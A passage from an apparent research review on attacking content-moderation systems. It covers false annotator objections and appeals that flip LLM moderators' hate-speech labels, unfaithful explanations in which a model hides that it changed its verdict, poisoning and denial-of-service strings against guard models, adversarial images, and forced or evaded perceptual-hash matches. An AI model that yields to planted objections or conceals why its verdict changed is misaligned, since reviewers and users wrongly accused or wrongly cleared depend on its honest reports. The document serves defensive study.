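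The combined objection lowered accuracy the most for every model except Gemini, which was least accurate when it received only the new rule. Adding a reason raised Gemini's accuracy to 51.6%, perhaps because a far-fetched reason makes the annotator less credible.

The last two columns show the fall in accuracy in percentage points and as a share of the starting accuracy. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 63.4%, which is 20.5 percentage points, or about 21 extra mistakes per 100 posts. Dividing 20.5 by the starting accuracy of 83.9 gives a relative fall of 24.5%. The relative fall is close to the attack's success rate, meaning the share of correct verdicts it reversed, because verdicts that were already wrong mostly stay wrong when the objection supports them. That rate is about one in four for GPT-5.1 and nearly one in two for Gemini.

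### Smearing and whitewashing compared

Smearing worked better than whitewashing on most models. When the combined objection was used on the Implicit Hate posts, the accuracy of GPT-5.1, Gemini, Qwen and Gemma fell on average by 69.7% on normal posts and 23.1% on hateful ones, in relative terms. Gemma had the largest gap, with a drop of 79% on normal posts and 4% on hateful ones.

In percentage points, the average gap is smaller, 41 compared with 20, and for Qwen it disappears. Qwen's accuracy fell 37 points on hateful posts, from 93.6% to 57.0%, and 34 points on normal posts, from 35.8% to 2.0%, so whitewashing appears slightly more damaging. But Qwen classified few normal posts correctly before the attack, and the attack reversed about 94% of those correct verdicts. The relative figure is more informative for someone deciding which attack to try.

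One likely reason for the asymmetry is that a slur stays visible whatever the annotator claims, but nothing in a harmless post can disprove a claim of hidden meaning. Llama, however, was more susceptible to whitewashing, and a boundary objection reversed over 99% of its correct verdicts on hateful posts.

Lu and colleagues describe the direction in which a model is easier to push as a stable trait of most models, but GPT-5.1 is an exception. In the Social Bias set, the combined objection reversed 28% of its verdicts on hateful posts and 22% of those on normal posts. In the Implicit Hate set, it reversed 20% of the verdicts on hateful posts and 42% of those on normal posts. A model's ordinary errors don't predict the direction. Before the attack, Gemma missed 35% of the hateful Social Bias posts and wrongly flagged only 9% of the normal ones. Although it leaned towards calling posts normal,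 it was far easier to push towards "hateful".

Smearing can shift a model's probabilities without changing its label. Across the tests of Qwen and Gemma on Social Bias posts, 57% of the smearing attempts changed a correct label. In 11% of the cases where the label stayed the same, the probability the model gave to the correct answer still shifted by more than 0.15. A platform that acts only above a certain probability could reach a different decision in those cases.

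### Repeated objections

An attacker may be able to object more than once. Lu and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.1 and Qwen by raising a boundary objection and a rationale objection one after the other, in both orders. They report that the second objection reduced accuracy by a further 18.3% on average for GPT-5.1 and 30.2% for Qwen. GPT-5.1 lost more accuracy when the rationale objection came first, and Qwen lost more when the boundary objection came first.

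Lu and colleagues also tried a neutral follow-up that only asked the model to reconsider. It didn't restore the original verdicts, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 9% to 14%. They take this as evidence that the first objection continues to influence the model. But a request to reconsider can itself suggest that the last answer was wrong. A cleaner control would ask the model to reconsider when nobody had objected.

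### Defences against false feedback

Lu and colleagues tried three defences that need no retraining, all against the combined objection. In the first, they placed a second annotator's comment, in favour of the correct label, before the false comment. Qwen's accuracy on the Social Bias posts rose from 22.3% to 53.7%, but it now labelled 99.8% of the hateful posts correctly and only 7.6% of the normal ones. Calling every post hateful would have scored 50%, so the defence mostly replaced one kind of error with another. A real platform doesn't know which label is correct, so it could only add a comment in favour of the model's first verdict, right or wrong.

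The other two defences were instructions that the model received after it had changed its label. One was to recheck the label and ignore any instructions in the annotator's comment, which raised Qwen's accuracy only to 28.3%. The other was to set aside the annotator's opinion and judge the text alone, which raised accuracy to 44.3%, still far below the original 75.9%. Gemma's accuracy rose by less than three points with either instruction.

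A platform could get the original verdict back by deleting the comment and starting a new session, but it would lose the benefit of honest feedback. When Lu and colleagues used the same kinds of comment to argue for the correct label, Qwen's accuracy on the Social Bias posts rose from 75.9% to 97.3%. False comments lowered it to 22.3%, so feedback should improve Qwen's overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 28% of the comments are false. Accepting a reviewer's correction is therefore often reasonable. However, an attacker won't spread false comments evenly but will aim them at particular people or posts.

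Further training worked much better than instructions. Lu and colleagues trained three small models on examples of this kind of exchange. Before training, the combined objection cut Llama's accuracy on the Social Bias posts from 72.8% to 4.2%. After training, accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.2%, and the results for Qwen and Gemma3-4B were similar. The small losses were mostly on normal posts. But the published results cover only false objections, so a model that had learned to disregard every annotator would do just as well on this test, even though it would also ignore valid corrections. No one designed a new attack against the trained models.

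### Who could send such feedback

The most obvious attacker is a malicious reviewer, but many reviewers have the final say and could enter a wrong decision without persuading a model. *HateBuffer* (2025), a paper on protecting moderators' mental health, describes systems in which people check the machine's decisions. It cites a 2024 report by the social network X, according to which software alone handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech. Persuading the model matters where a reviewer can comment but the model's second verdict takes effect. It might also help a reviewer who wants the record to show that the model agreed.

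Ordinary users may have a similar channel. Kath and colleagues describe chatbots that handle the first stage of an appeal and let users add context or a rebuttal. People who report posts can often give reasons too, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires reports of illegal content to explain why the content is illegal (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*). If a platform passes that explanation to a moderator model, a malicious reporter can use it for smearing, and someone who posted hateful content can use an appeal for whitewashing.

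Lu and colleagues attributed every objection in the experiment to a trained annotator, an advantage these users would lack. A user's complaint may influence models less, but the study did not test the same arguments under a user's name, so it is hard to know how much of the effect a user could achieve. A platform can at least label the source of each comment truthfully. A user who writes in an appeal that a trained annotator has already approved the post is attempting prompt injection.

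The results may not hold for newer models. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 and leave newly released models to future work. Majumdar and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 for Bluesky posts. More accurate models are not necessarily more resistant to the attack. Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5 models with two, four and nine billion parameters. Accuracy on the Social Bias posts rose with size before the attack, from 64.8% to 78.8%, but fell with size after the combined objection, from 42.6% to 19.6%. The smallest model did best after the attack only because it called nearly everything hateful, getting 80% of the hateful posts right and 5% of the normal ones.

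### Wrong explanations that sway people

The model also influences the reviewer, who often reads an explanation the model wrote. This explanation can be unfaithful, meaning it leaves out what determined the verdict.

In the false-feedback experiment, Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to explain its final labels. After boundary objections on the Implicit Hate posts, 34% of the explanations cited evidence from the post for the annotator's label without mentioning that Qwen had changed its answer. Only 8% disclosed the change. An auditor reading the first kind might conclude that the post was clearly hateful and never look at the objection. Disclosure was more common after rationale objections, occurring in up to 48% of cases.

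In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) measured how such explanations affect people. They asked GPT-3 to explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and also why it was not, so one of the two explanations for every tweet argued for the wrong label. The 2,400 participants rated how hateful the tweets were on a scale from 1 to 5, some with an explanation and some without.

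People who read no explanation gave an average score of 3.16 to tweets that the original dataset labelled normal. The average rose to 3.64 when people read a short argument that the tweets were hateful, and fell to 2.73 when they read one that the tweets were not. For hateful tweets, a short argument that they were harmless lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57. The tweets were the same each time, so fluent text alone shifted opinions by up to half a point.

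Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority label differed from the one other raters had given it without an explanation, which is not necessarily the correct label. Each majority came from only three people, and the dataset's own annotators had disagreed about half of the tweets. Two groups of three would sometimes disagree about such tweets even if neither had read an explanation, so part of the 20% is probably chance. The shifts in the average scores are better evidence that the explanations influenced people. The raters were online survey workers, although Kath and colleagues describe them as moderators, and professionals who know the policy might be harder to sway.

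An experiment on fact-checking shows the harm more clearly because its questions had definite answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged whether difficult claims based on Wikipedia were true. ChatGPT's explanations, which reached the right answer 78% of the time, raised people's accuracy from 59% to 74%. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the correct ones, so they probably hadn't noticed a difference. Both experiments date from 2023 and used older models, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, right or wrong.

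One remedy is to show the arguments for both sides. In the hate-speech experiment, this returned average scores almost exactly to their level without explanations. But the more detailed pairs of explanations averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with them never scrolled to the end. Si and colleagues found that two-sided explanations reduced misplaced trust, but people did no better with them than with passages from a search engine.

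Sekwenz and colleagues tested the idea on a task closer to moderation. They showed 450 people in Germany a simulated social-media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and asked them to report the illegal ones under the correct section of German law. The AI recommended a single section to one group, with a short justification. A second group saw arguments for and against several sections, and a third group had no help. For each person in the first two groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

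When the AI was wrong, 46% of the people with a single recommendation chose the correct section, compared with 74% of those who saw both sides. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean the two-sided design is better unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The AI's errors were most harmful when it suggested a plausible but incorrect law. People ignored irrelevant suggestions more easily. An attacker who wants to mislead a reviewer would therefore do better with a slightly wrong argument than with an absurd one.

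Choosing the right law didn't make people more lenient. Where the AI had suggested too broad a law, 92% of those who saw both sides still chose a severe penalty such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a single recommendation, though this difference could also be chance. Two coders found no reliable difference between the groups in the quality of people's own reasons, so the detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a single recommendation can make those reasons worse than having no help.

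In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the wrong explanations or the model made its own mistakes. None tested the full attack, in which a malicious reporter deceives the model and a reviewer then accepts the model's explanation. Each step has worked separately in the laboratory, but a reviewer who reads the original post and knows the policy may still stop the attack.

### Poisoned labels and ordinary bias

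False feedback affects one decision, but if the platform saves that decision as a training example, the example can affect later decisions. This is a form of data poisoning, and there is little direct evidence of it in moderation. Kath and colleagues cite a hidden-trigger attack that changed 1% of the training examples, but it targeted models that write text. It is plausible, though only inferred, that a moderation model trained on planted labels could learn to pass any post containing a trigger phrase.

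An attacker needs more access when the training set is larger. One per cent of 5,000 examples is 50 posts, which one dishonest contractor could label in a morning, but one per cent of a million is 10,000. User reports are a less certain route, because a report normally becomes a label only after a person or system accepts it. False feedback could get it accepted. Suppose a group of users can comment on verdicts with an annotator's authority, and they object to 300 harmless posts about one religious minority. Gemma changed its correct label on about two-thirds of normal Social Bias posts after a combined objection. At that rate, about 200 of the 300 posts would enter the training data as hate speech. In a set of 20,000, that is one per cent. This could teach the next model to associate the minority with hate, though it wouldn't plant a hidden trigger.

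Label bias can have the same effect without an attacker. Becker and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human ones on the original HateBench texts. The model had labelled 748 of the harmless texts (about 18%) as hateful and 270 of the hateful texts (about 7%) as harmless. Kath and colleagues cite research in which the direction of such errors depended on how the model was trained. Models trained mainly to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, flagged too little abuse, while models adjusted with human ratings of their answers, such as GPT-3.5, flagged too much.

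People's labels are biased too. In a study cited by Kath and colleagues, annotators who tended to think badly of themselves labelled more messages as harmful than others did. Some models refuse to write certain kinds of abuse, so synthetic data from them includes few examples for training a classifier. Such errors affect some users more than others. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes how systems misclassify African-American English as abusive, which can silence the people who speak it.

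A platform can't tell from a single wrong label whether bias or an attack caused it, so it has to look for patterns. Bias usually shows up when auditors compare error rates across groups or dialects, because the same mistake recurs in ordinary posts. A hidden trigger may not affect ordinary posts, so a poisoned model can pass every routine accuracy test. Kath and colleagues mention methods that trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples, but these need a lot of computing. If the platform has recorded who supplied each label, it can first check whether the suspicious ones came from a few accounts.

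## Demonstrations that protective systems can be turned against innocent people

An attacker can use a detector to do harm without touching its instructions, feedback or training data. If a platform blocks a request or closes an account whenever its detector flags something, the attacker only has to get material that triggers the detector into an innocent person's hands. The people who run the detector have even more power, because they decide what it looks for.

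### Blocking other people's requests

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) describes a denial-of-service attack, which stops legitimate users from using a service. The attack causes false positives in guard models, whereas most attacks on these models aim for false negatives. The experiment used models that were current in 2024. Many programs that connect to an LLM wrap each question in a template, a standard text kept in a file on the user's computer. The simulated attacker adds a short string to the victim's template, either through a software flaw or by tricking the victim into installing a template that already contains it. The string is then included with every question the victim sends, and the guard model rejects most of those questions.

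A search program tried many variations of the strings and kept those that were short, effective and not obviously harmful. When the attacker had full access to Llama Guard 3, strings of about 30 characters made the model block 97% of ordinary questions on subjects such as mathematics and programming. When the attacker could not see the model's workings, the model still blocked about 85% of questions with the string at the beginning or end, and 51% with it at a random place.

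OpenAI's chatbots resisted better, with GPT-3.5 refusing at most 53% of the questions and GPT-4o at most 16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's reasoning protects it, but they did not test this. The comparison also mixes two kinds of safeguard, since Llama Guard only classifies requests while a chatbot decides whether to answer them.

Two existing defences reduced the number of blocked questions but left the guard model catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagging over 10% of harmless ones, even with no attack under way.

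The practical danger is limited because someone who can edit files on a victim's computer could do far worse than block a few questions. Zhang and colleagues reply that this attack is harder to notice than one that shuts the program down. A victim who gets a refusal may well blame the provider or their own wording.

Later work has made such blocking more selective. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, used data poisoning on Llama Guard 4. When 1% of the training examples were planted, the model flagged 95% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. A developer who checks only the overall error rate could miss this, because most users would notice nothing. An attacker may also want staff to stop trusting warnings. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a way to set off software that detects manipulated text while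 the classifier behind it still gives the right answer.

### Harmless pictures that guard models call criminal

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that no longer requires breaking into the victim's computer. The attacker alters a harmless picture, such as a landscape, and publishes it. When someone downloads the picture and uploads it to another service, perhaps to have it edited, that service's guard model flags them.

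The attacker doesn't know what people will ask for when they upload the picture. Shi and colleagues therefore made the altered picture resemble a collection of violent and sexual images in the guard model's internal representation, so that the picture alone would trigger a rejection. In the main test, they allowed each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, to change by at most 16.

In tests on four guard models, using about 200 everyday photographs each paired with ten realistic requests, between 76% and 86% of the attempts ended in a false alarm, depending on the model and the set of photographs. The attacker could also choose the accusation. When the target was "violent crimes" or "sex-related crimes", Llama Guard 3 Vision reported that category about 80% of the time. A blocked request is a nuisance, but a record of attempted uploads of sexual crime could cause somebody to lose an account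 or lead to police involvement. The smearing attack with false reviewer feedback also made harmless content look hateful, but it needed somebody to argue that the content was hateful, whereas this attack needs only the picture.

The attack is seriously limited because the attacker needs a full copy of the guard model they want to fool, and pictures made for one model fooled the other three less than 4% of the time. It therefore threatens services that use a guard model anyone can download, if the attacker knows which one. Routine image processing gives little protection. When the pictures could change by at most 8 steps, JPEG compression reduced the success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues call the alterations imperceptible, but they judged this from sample images and a similarity score rather than by asking viewers.

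Before the attack, the four models flagged between 0% and 0.4% of the test material. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) warns against reading these figures as normal false positive rates. The figures are low because the researchers had removed pictures that the guard model flagged and rewritten requests that triggered it.

### How perceptual hashing works

Hash matching is older than guard models and has graver consequences, because platforms use it mainly to find CSAM. A perceptual hash condenses the look of a picture into a short row of ones and zeros, or bits. The method called aHash is one of the simplest:

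1. The software shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey cells.
2. It calculates the average brightness of the 64 cells.
3. It writes a 1 for each cell brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others, which gives a hash of 64 bits.
4. It compares this hash with every hash on a list of known images and counts the bits that differ.
5. It flags the picture if the count for any listed image is no higher than a set threshold.

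The software compares the hash of a new picture, *h*(*X*), with a hash on the list, *h*(*Y*), and reports a match when the number of differing bits is no greater than a threshold *T*, or *d*(*h*(*X*), *h*(*Y*)) ≤ *T*. With a threshold of 5, a copy whose hash differs in 4 bits matches, but one whose hash differs in 6 bits does not.

Companies' systems for detecting CSAM work the same way but summarize the picture better. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which over 70 companies use, produces a 1,152-bit summary. Meta's PDQ records broad patterns of light and dark in 256 bits. Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to describe the picture in 128 numbers. It then computes 96 different weighted sums of those numbers and records a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on whether the sum is positive or negative.

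A cryptographic hash, which software uses to check that a file is intact, changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it misses a copy that somebody has saved again at lower quality. A perceptual hash changes gradually with the picture, which lets it catch such copies but also lets an attacker work out which small alterations move the hash. The attacker can then move the hash of an abuse image away from those on the list of known abuse images to evade detection, or move the hash of a harmless image towards one on the list.

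### Forced collisions

A collision occurs when two different pictures have the same hash, or hashes close enough to match. Some collisions are accidental. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attacker could cause collisions deliberately in NeuralHash.

The researchers copied the neural network from a Mac computer, so their attacker had full access to it. In place of an abuse database, they used the hashes of 20,580 photographs of dogs. For each of 10,000 other pictures, the attack program found the dog hash closest to the picture's own and adjusted the picture in small steps to make the two hashes identical. It succeeded with 90.8% of the pictures. Most of the altered versions contained patches of unnatural colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

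To frame someone this way, an attacker also needs hashes from the real list, which Apple planned to store on phones only in encrypted form. Struppek and colleagues point out that someone with a collection of abuse images could compute their hashes, some of which would probably be on the list. People who already possess illegal material are therefore best able to carry out this attack.

Forcing a collision without access to the network is much harder. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) allowed an attacker 5,000 tries per picture and required the new hash to differ from the target hash in no more than 10% of its bits. No attempt on PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash succeeded. The paper also cites an earlier test with success rates of 83% on PhotoDNA and 100% on PDQ, but that attacker had hundreds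 of thousands to millions of tries, could change the picture more visibly and could leave up to 30% of the bits different.

Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, describes what attackers could do if a list of PhotoDNA hashes leaked. They could alter legal adult pornography to match the hashes and swamp the US system for reporting child abuse. They could also trick chosen victims into uploading harmless-looking pictures that match, so that the platform closes their accounts. Grimm compares this with swatting, making a false emergency call to send armed police to a victim's home. He presents the leak as speculation, but something close to the second attack had already happened on the chat platform Discord.

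### The Discord case

In 2023, people on Discord promised others a reward for posting a particular picture of an adolescent with headphones eating popcorn at a computer. Those who posted it received no reward, and Discord automatically closed their accounts without notice or explanation.

According to Grimm, who relies on two earlier accounts, the picture was apparently a still from a longer video that qualifies as CSAM because of what happens later. Discord's staff had added hashes of the video, including its harmless opening, to the database. The software correctly matched the still to an entry that should not have been there. Nobody had altered the picture or forced a hash collision.

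Grimm's report is the best evidence that people have used CSAM scanning to harm others outside the laboratory. It describes a single case secondhand, and nobody knows how many users lost their accounts. The attackers needed no technical skill, only the knowledge that the picture triggered a ban. Better hashing would not have helped, because the problems were the list and the automatic punishment. A person who looked at the picture before closing the account would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

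Company statistics cannot show how often protective systems are turned against innocent people. In 2023, Meta reversed 3.1% of its removals for child sexual exploitation, while Microsoft reversed 1.1% of its account closures and Pinterest 12.8%. These figures combine ordinary errors with any caused by attacks, and omit mistakes that nobody contested.

Even a correct match may point to someone who meant no harm. Grimm cites a review by Meta of 150 accounts it had reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. More than 75% showed no malicious intent. They included people who had shared an image in outrage or as a tasteless joke, and teenagers who had consensually exchanged pictures of themselves. Sharing the image may still be illegal and hurt the child in it, but a match is weak evidence of motive. An attacker could also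 exploit this by sending a genuine abuse image to a group and urging its members to spread the word about it.

### Two studies of evasion that seem to contradict each other

Researchers disagree about whether perceptual hashes can withstand a determined attacker. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) got more than 99.9% of images past detection and expressed serious doubts about scanning with such hashes. Madden and colleagues found "notable robustness" in the three systems they tested and accused earlier studies of ignoring the limits that real attackers face. Both studies simulated a person trying to alter a listed image slightly so that it no longer matches. They used harmless pictures from a public collection in place of abuse images.

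| | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashes tested | pHash (two versions), aHash, dHash, PDQ | PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash |
| Images attacked per hash | 10,000 | 100 |
| What the attacker knows | The hash of any picture submitted, and the threshold | The hash of any picture submitted |
| Tries per image | Up to 8 million | Up to 5,000 |
| Permitted change to the image | As small as possible, with no fixed limit | An average of 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
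| What counts as evasion for PDQ | More than 70, 85 or 90 of the 256 bits differ | At least 30% of the bits (77 of 256) differ |
| Success against PDQ | 100% | At most 1% |

PDQ is the only system that appears in both studies, so it offers the fairest comparison. Part of the gap in results comes from how much the attack was allowed to change each picture. Jain and colleagues let the attack alter a picture more and more until it succeeded. Applying a limit of 0.1 per pixel to their results at the highest threshold lowers the success rate against PDQ from 100% to 73%.

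The definition of evasion cannot explain the remaining difference between 73% and 1%, because at the highest threshold Jain and colleagues required more than 90 bits to differ, which is stricter than the 77 that Madden and colleagues required. The number of tries probably explains most of it. The attack by Jain and colleagues used 800 tries for each small adjustment and needed a few hundred adjustments for most images. An attacker limited to 5,000 tries could make only six adjustments.

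The realistic number of tries depends on where the hashing is done. If it is done on the user's phone, the attacker can run the software as often as he likes without anyone seeing the results, so the assumptions of Jain and colleagues fit better. If it is done on the platform's servers, even 5,000 tries is a high estimate, because the attacker learns only whether the platform removed the picture, not its hash, and each failed upload could lead to a police investigation.

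The claim of robustness is also weaker than it sounds. The best attack that Madden and colleagues tried got only 1% of images past PDQ and 28% past NeuralHash, but it got 92% past PhotoDNA. Their conclusion nevertheless describes all three as robust. The results depend heavily on how many bits have to differ before an image counts as undetected:

| Share of bits that must differ | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
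| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |

Madden and colleagues chose 30% because most pairs of unrelated pictures have hashes that differ in more than 30% of their bits. But a platform that counted any smaller difference as a match would also flag some unrelated pictures. A stricter limit would make evasion easier. If only 10% of the bits could differ, nearly every attack on NeuralHash would succeed.

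Some evaders would not need an attack program. Madden and colleagues applied ordinary photo-app edits to 1,000 pictures. Compression and resizing never changed as many as 30% of the hash's bits, but one common edit did so in at least 96% of the pictures for all three systems. That edit changes too many pixels to stay within the limit the researchers set for their attack programs, but the picture remains just as recognisable to a viewer. Developers might be able to fix this weakness by training or designing the hash to ignore the edit.

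A platform can catch more altered copies by raising the threshold, but this also produces more false matches. Jain and colleagues estimate that thresholds high enough to make their attack difficult would probably flag more than a billion images a day on a large messaging service. Nearly all of them would be harmless, for the same reason that false flags overwhelmed the invented platform that handled a billion messages. Adding the altered versions to the list would not solve the problem either, because the attack can produce many versions of one picture.

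### Private material in hashes and trained models

Some services help people block intimate pictures that their partners threaten to publish. The victim's device computes a hash of the picture, and the service sends only the hash to participating platforms, so no stranger has to see the picture. This protects the victim only if nobody can turn the hash back into a picture, an attack called hash inversion.

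Microsoft has claimed that PhotoDNA hashes are irreversible, and Madden and colleagues largely agree. They trained a model to reconstruct images from hashes, and it produced nothing meaningful for a varied collection of photographs. From PhotoDNA hashes of celebrity portraits it produced faces, but nobody could match them to the right people. By contrast, *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports successful attacks on PhotoDNA and what it calls the first known attacks on PDQ and NeuralHash.

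What the attacker knows beforehand helps reconcile the two findings. Inversion worked best for Madden and colleagues when all the pictures were of one kind, because the model could fill in what such pictures usually look like. An attacker who steals hashes from a service for intimate images knows what kind of picture they came from. He might recover a pose or an outline even if he could not recognise the face, and a victim could reasonably regard that as an exposure. A blurred outline of the wrong body would harm her less, but she could not know whether the outline he recovered was hers.

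Researchers have demonstrated some leakage from hashes but disagree about how much. The evidence that trained moderator models could also leak is weaker, because it is inferred from how language models behave in general. Language models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them, so a model trained on victims' reports or private chats could in principle reveal them to someone who questions it skilfully. The risk depends on what the model can output. A model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" reveals very little per question, but one that writes explanations or answers victims' questions could repeat a name or a whole sentence.

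Image classifiers for CSAM may not contain any abuse images that an attacker could extract. Grimm notes that developers can't simply train a model on such images, because possessing them is illegal. Instead, they combine classifiers trained on legal material, such as one for sexual activity and another for age.

### Tools that help the wrong people

An abuser can use a detector to find out which of his drafts will get through. Shen and colleagues demonstrated this by attacking hate-speech detectors, and Jain and colleagues used the hash function in the same way for pictures. Companies make this harder when they keep their detectors private, but they also prevent outsiders from finding errors. For many years nobody outside Microsoft could examine PhotoDNA properly, until others used its behaviour to work out how it functions.

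Synthetic training data can also serve both defense and attack. To prepare a guard model for new attacks, a developer may have an LLM write many variations of a harmful prompt that somebody has used. Anyone who steals these variations could use them as new attacks. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to write such variations, while Google's models wrote them because developers can adjust their safety filters. The refusals make sense, since a model can't easily tell whether a defender or an attacker is asking. The risk that somebody will reuse defensive data for abuse is still only theoretical. Attackers can already download models that write abuse on request, so a stolen collection would mainly save them time.

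Investigators could also misuse the characters they play. Police officers and adult volunteers already pose as children to find groomers, and an LLM could keep up hundreds of these conversations at once. With a new character description, investigators could use the same software to befriend members of a protest movement or collect personal details from people who have done nothing wrong. A persona that pressed for sexual talk might draw someone into an offence they would not otherwise have committed. These concerns are based on what the software could do, and the research on detectors described here doesn't test them.

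### Scanning for something else

Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message, and the company that carries it cannot check it for CSAM. Client-side scanning checks messages on the user's device before they are encrypted. In Apple's version, announced in 2021, the phone would compute a NeuralHash for each picture being uploaded to iCloud and compare it with an encrypted list of hashes of known CSAM.

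Critics object that the software could be used to search for images other than child abuse, because it only compares hashes, and the hash of a protest poster looks no different from that of an abuse image. A government could extend the search by adding hashes to the list, and users could not tell because they can't read the list. Struppek and colleagues cite a paper by Hal Abelson and other security researchers, who expect great pressure to expand such systems once they exist and little chance for the public to resist.

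Struppek and colleagues warn of a subtler attack that leaves the list unchanged. A state official could alter a picture popular with a political movement until it matches an entry for an abuse image, then spread it on social media. Supporters of the movement would save it, their phones would report a match, and the authorities would learn who they are. The researchers demonstrated only the technical step, by giving a photograph of a protest march the same hash as an unrelated target picture.

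Extending the scanning to other material would be easier still if a moderator model did it, because the operator would only have to reword the policy. Unlike a hash list, the model would also detect criticism that nobody had published before.

Defenders of scanning argue first that it is needed. NCMEC received over 21 million reports of child sexual exploitation in 2020, and encryption could hide many of the images behind them. Platforms often report the same file more than once, so the total overstates the number of separate images, but even a much smaller number would mean that images of many children's abuse are still circulating. Critics have to explain how else anyone would find those images.

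Defenders also point to limits on what these systems may be used for. Apple said that it would check only pictures being uploaded to iCloud and that its lists would come from NCMEC and other child protection organisations. The European Union's temporary regulation of 2021 allowed companies to process private communications only to detect and report child sexual abuse. Such limits protect against a careless employee or a company that wants to sell advertising, but less so against a government that can rewrite the law, which is what most worries critics.

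Apple also described the risk of wrongly flagging an account as low, partly because it would examine an account only after several matches. Requiring several matches does make accidental flags much less likely. If a harmless picture has a one-in-a-million chance of matching and a user stores 10,000 pictures, the chance of at least one false match is about 1%, but the chance of two or more is only about 1 in 20,000. This calculation assumes that false matches occur independently, which isn't true in an attack, because someone who can force one collision can force thirty and send them all to the same person.

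Human review is the strongest safeguard against forced collisions. It would protect most people whom an attacker tries to frame with harmless pictures, because anyone who opens the file will see that it is harmless. Review could fail in Grimm's scenario, where the attacker alters legal pornography of a young-looking adult to match a listed abuse image. The reviewer then sees a sexual picture of a person whose age is hard to judge, flagged as a match with a known abuse image. If the platform has access to the original image on the list, the reviewer could settle the matter by comparing the two.

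## Audits and incidents on live platforms

In the laboratory experiments, researchers could count every miss because they had chosen the abusive texts themselves. Live platforms have no complete list of abusive messages, so outsiders have to look for abuse among the messages that got through, and operators mostly count the abuse they caught.

### What got past the Roblox chat filter

Roblox is an online gaming platform with nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children. Its software checks chat messages before they appear and replaces forbidden words with hash signs. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe their paper, *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, as the first independent study of this filter.

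Roblox doesn't let outsiders download its chat, and messages soon vanish from the screen. The researchers therefore joined public servers of four popular games, in the versions for ages 9 and over and 13 and over, and recorded the chat window without taking part. A script kept the idle player connected and changed servers every hour. Text-recognition software extracted 2,040,839 messages by 105,214 users from 336 hours of footage from 2024 and 2025. In a two-hour test, the software recovered 92% of the messages transcribed by hand. According to the paper, the team recorded each game and age group continuously for seven days, which would have produced 1,344 hours, not 336.

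The filter had masked part of 88,273 messages, about 4%. To find harm in the text that was still readable, the team split the chat into 38,856 conversations of about 50 lines each and gave them to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It was the best of four models they had compared on 2,000 hand-labelled conversations, but it caught only 71% of the unsafe ones, and only 31% of those it flagged were unsafe. The team therefore kept only the 5,208 conversations the model had labelled definitely unsafe. They read 440 of these, stopping in each category when no new pattern appeared, and agreed with the model on 322, or 73%.

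In some of the confirmed cases, players pressed others for their age, address or pictures, offered game items in exchange for explicit images, or suggested moving to another app. Other cases contained racist insults, sexual role play, threats and talk of suicide. In one, a group of players shared somebody's password and discussed logging into his account.

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that grooming dominated, but this partly reflects how many conversations they read in each category. In the model's counts, profanity and bullying were both more common. The researchers checked 80 grooming cases and confirmed 54, but checked only 60 bullying cases and confirmed 51. They could see what players typed but not their ages, so some of the "grooming" may have been between two teenagers. Other examples are also ambiguous, such as "HELP IM DYING", which is listed under self-harm but may describe what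 is happening to the player's character.

### Harm spread over several messages

The filter was good at masking single rude words but often missed harm that built up over a conversation. In one case, two players said they wanted to see each other, one described where they were and which cars were outside, and they went on to discuss an address and a meeting that day. Each line could have come from a chat between school friends, so a filter that checks one line at a time would pass them all. In a role-playing game, the house and the cars might be part of the game, so even a person who reads the whole exchange may be unsure whether it is harmful.

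The filter appears, from its output, to work line by line. However, Roblox says its AI takes context into account, and the filter sometimes masked whole phrases rather than single words.

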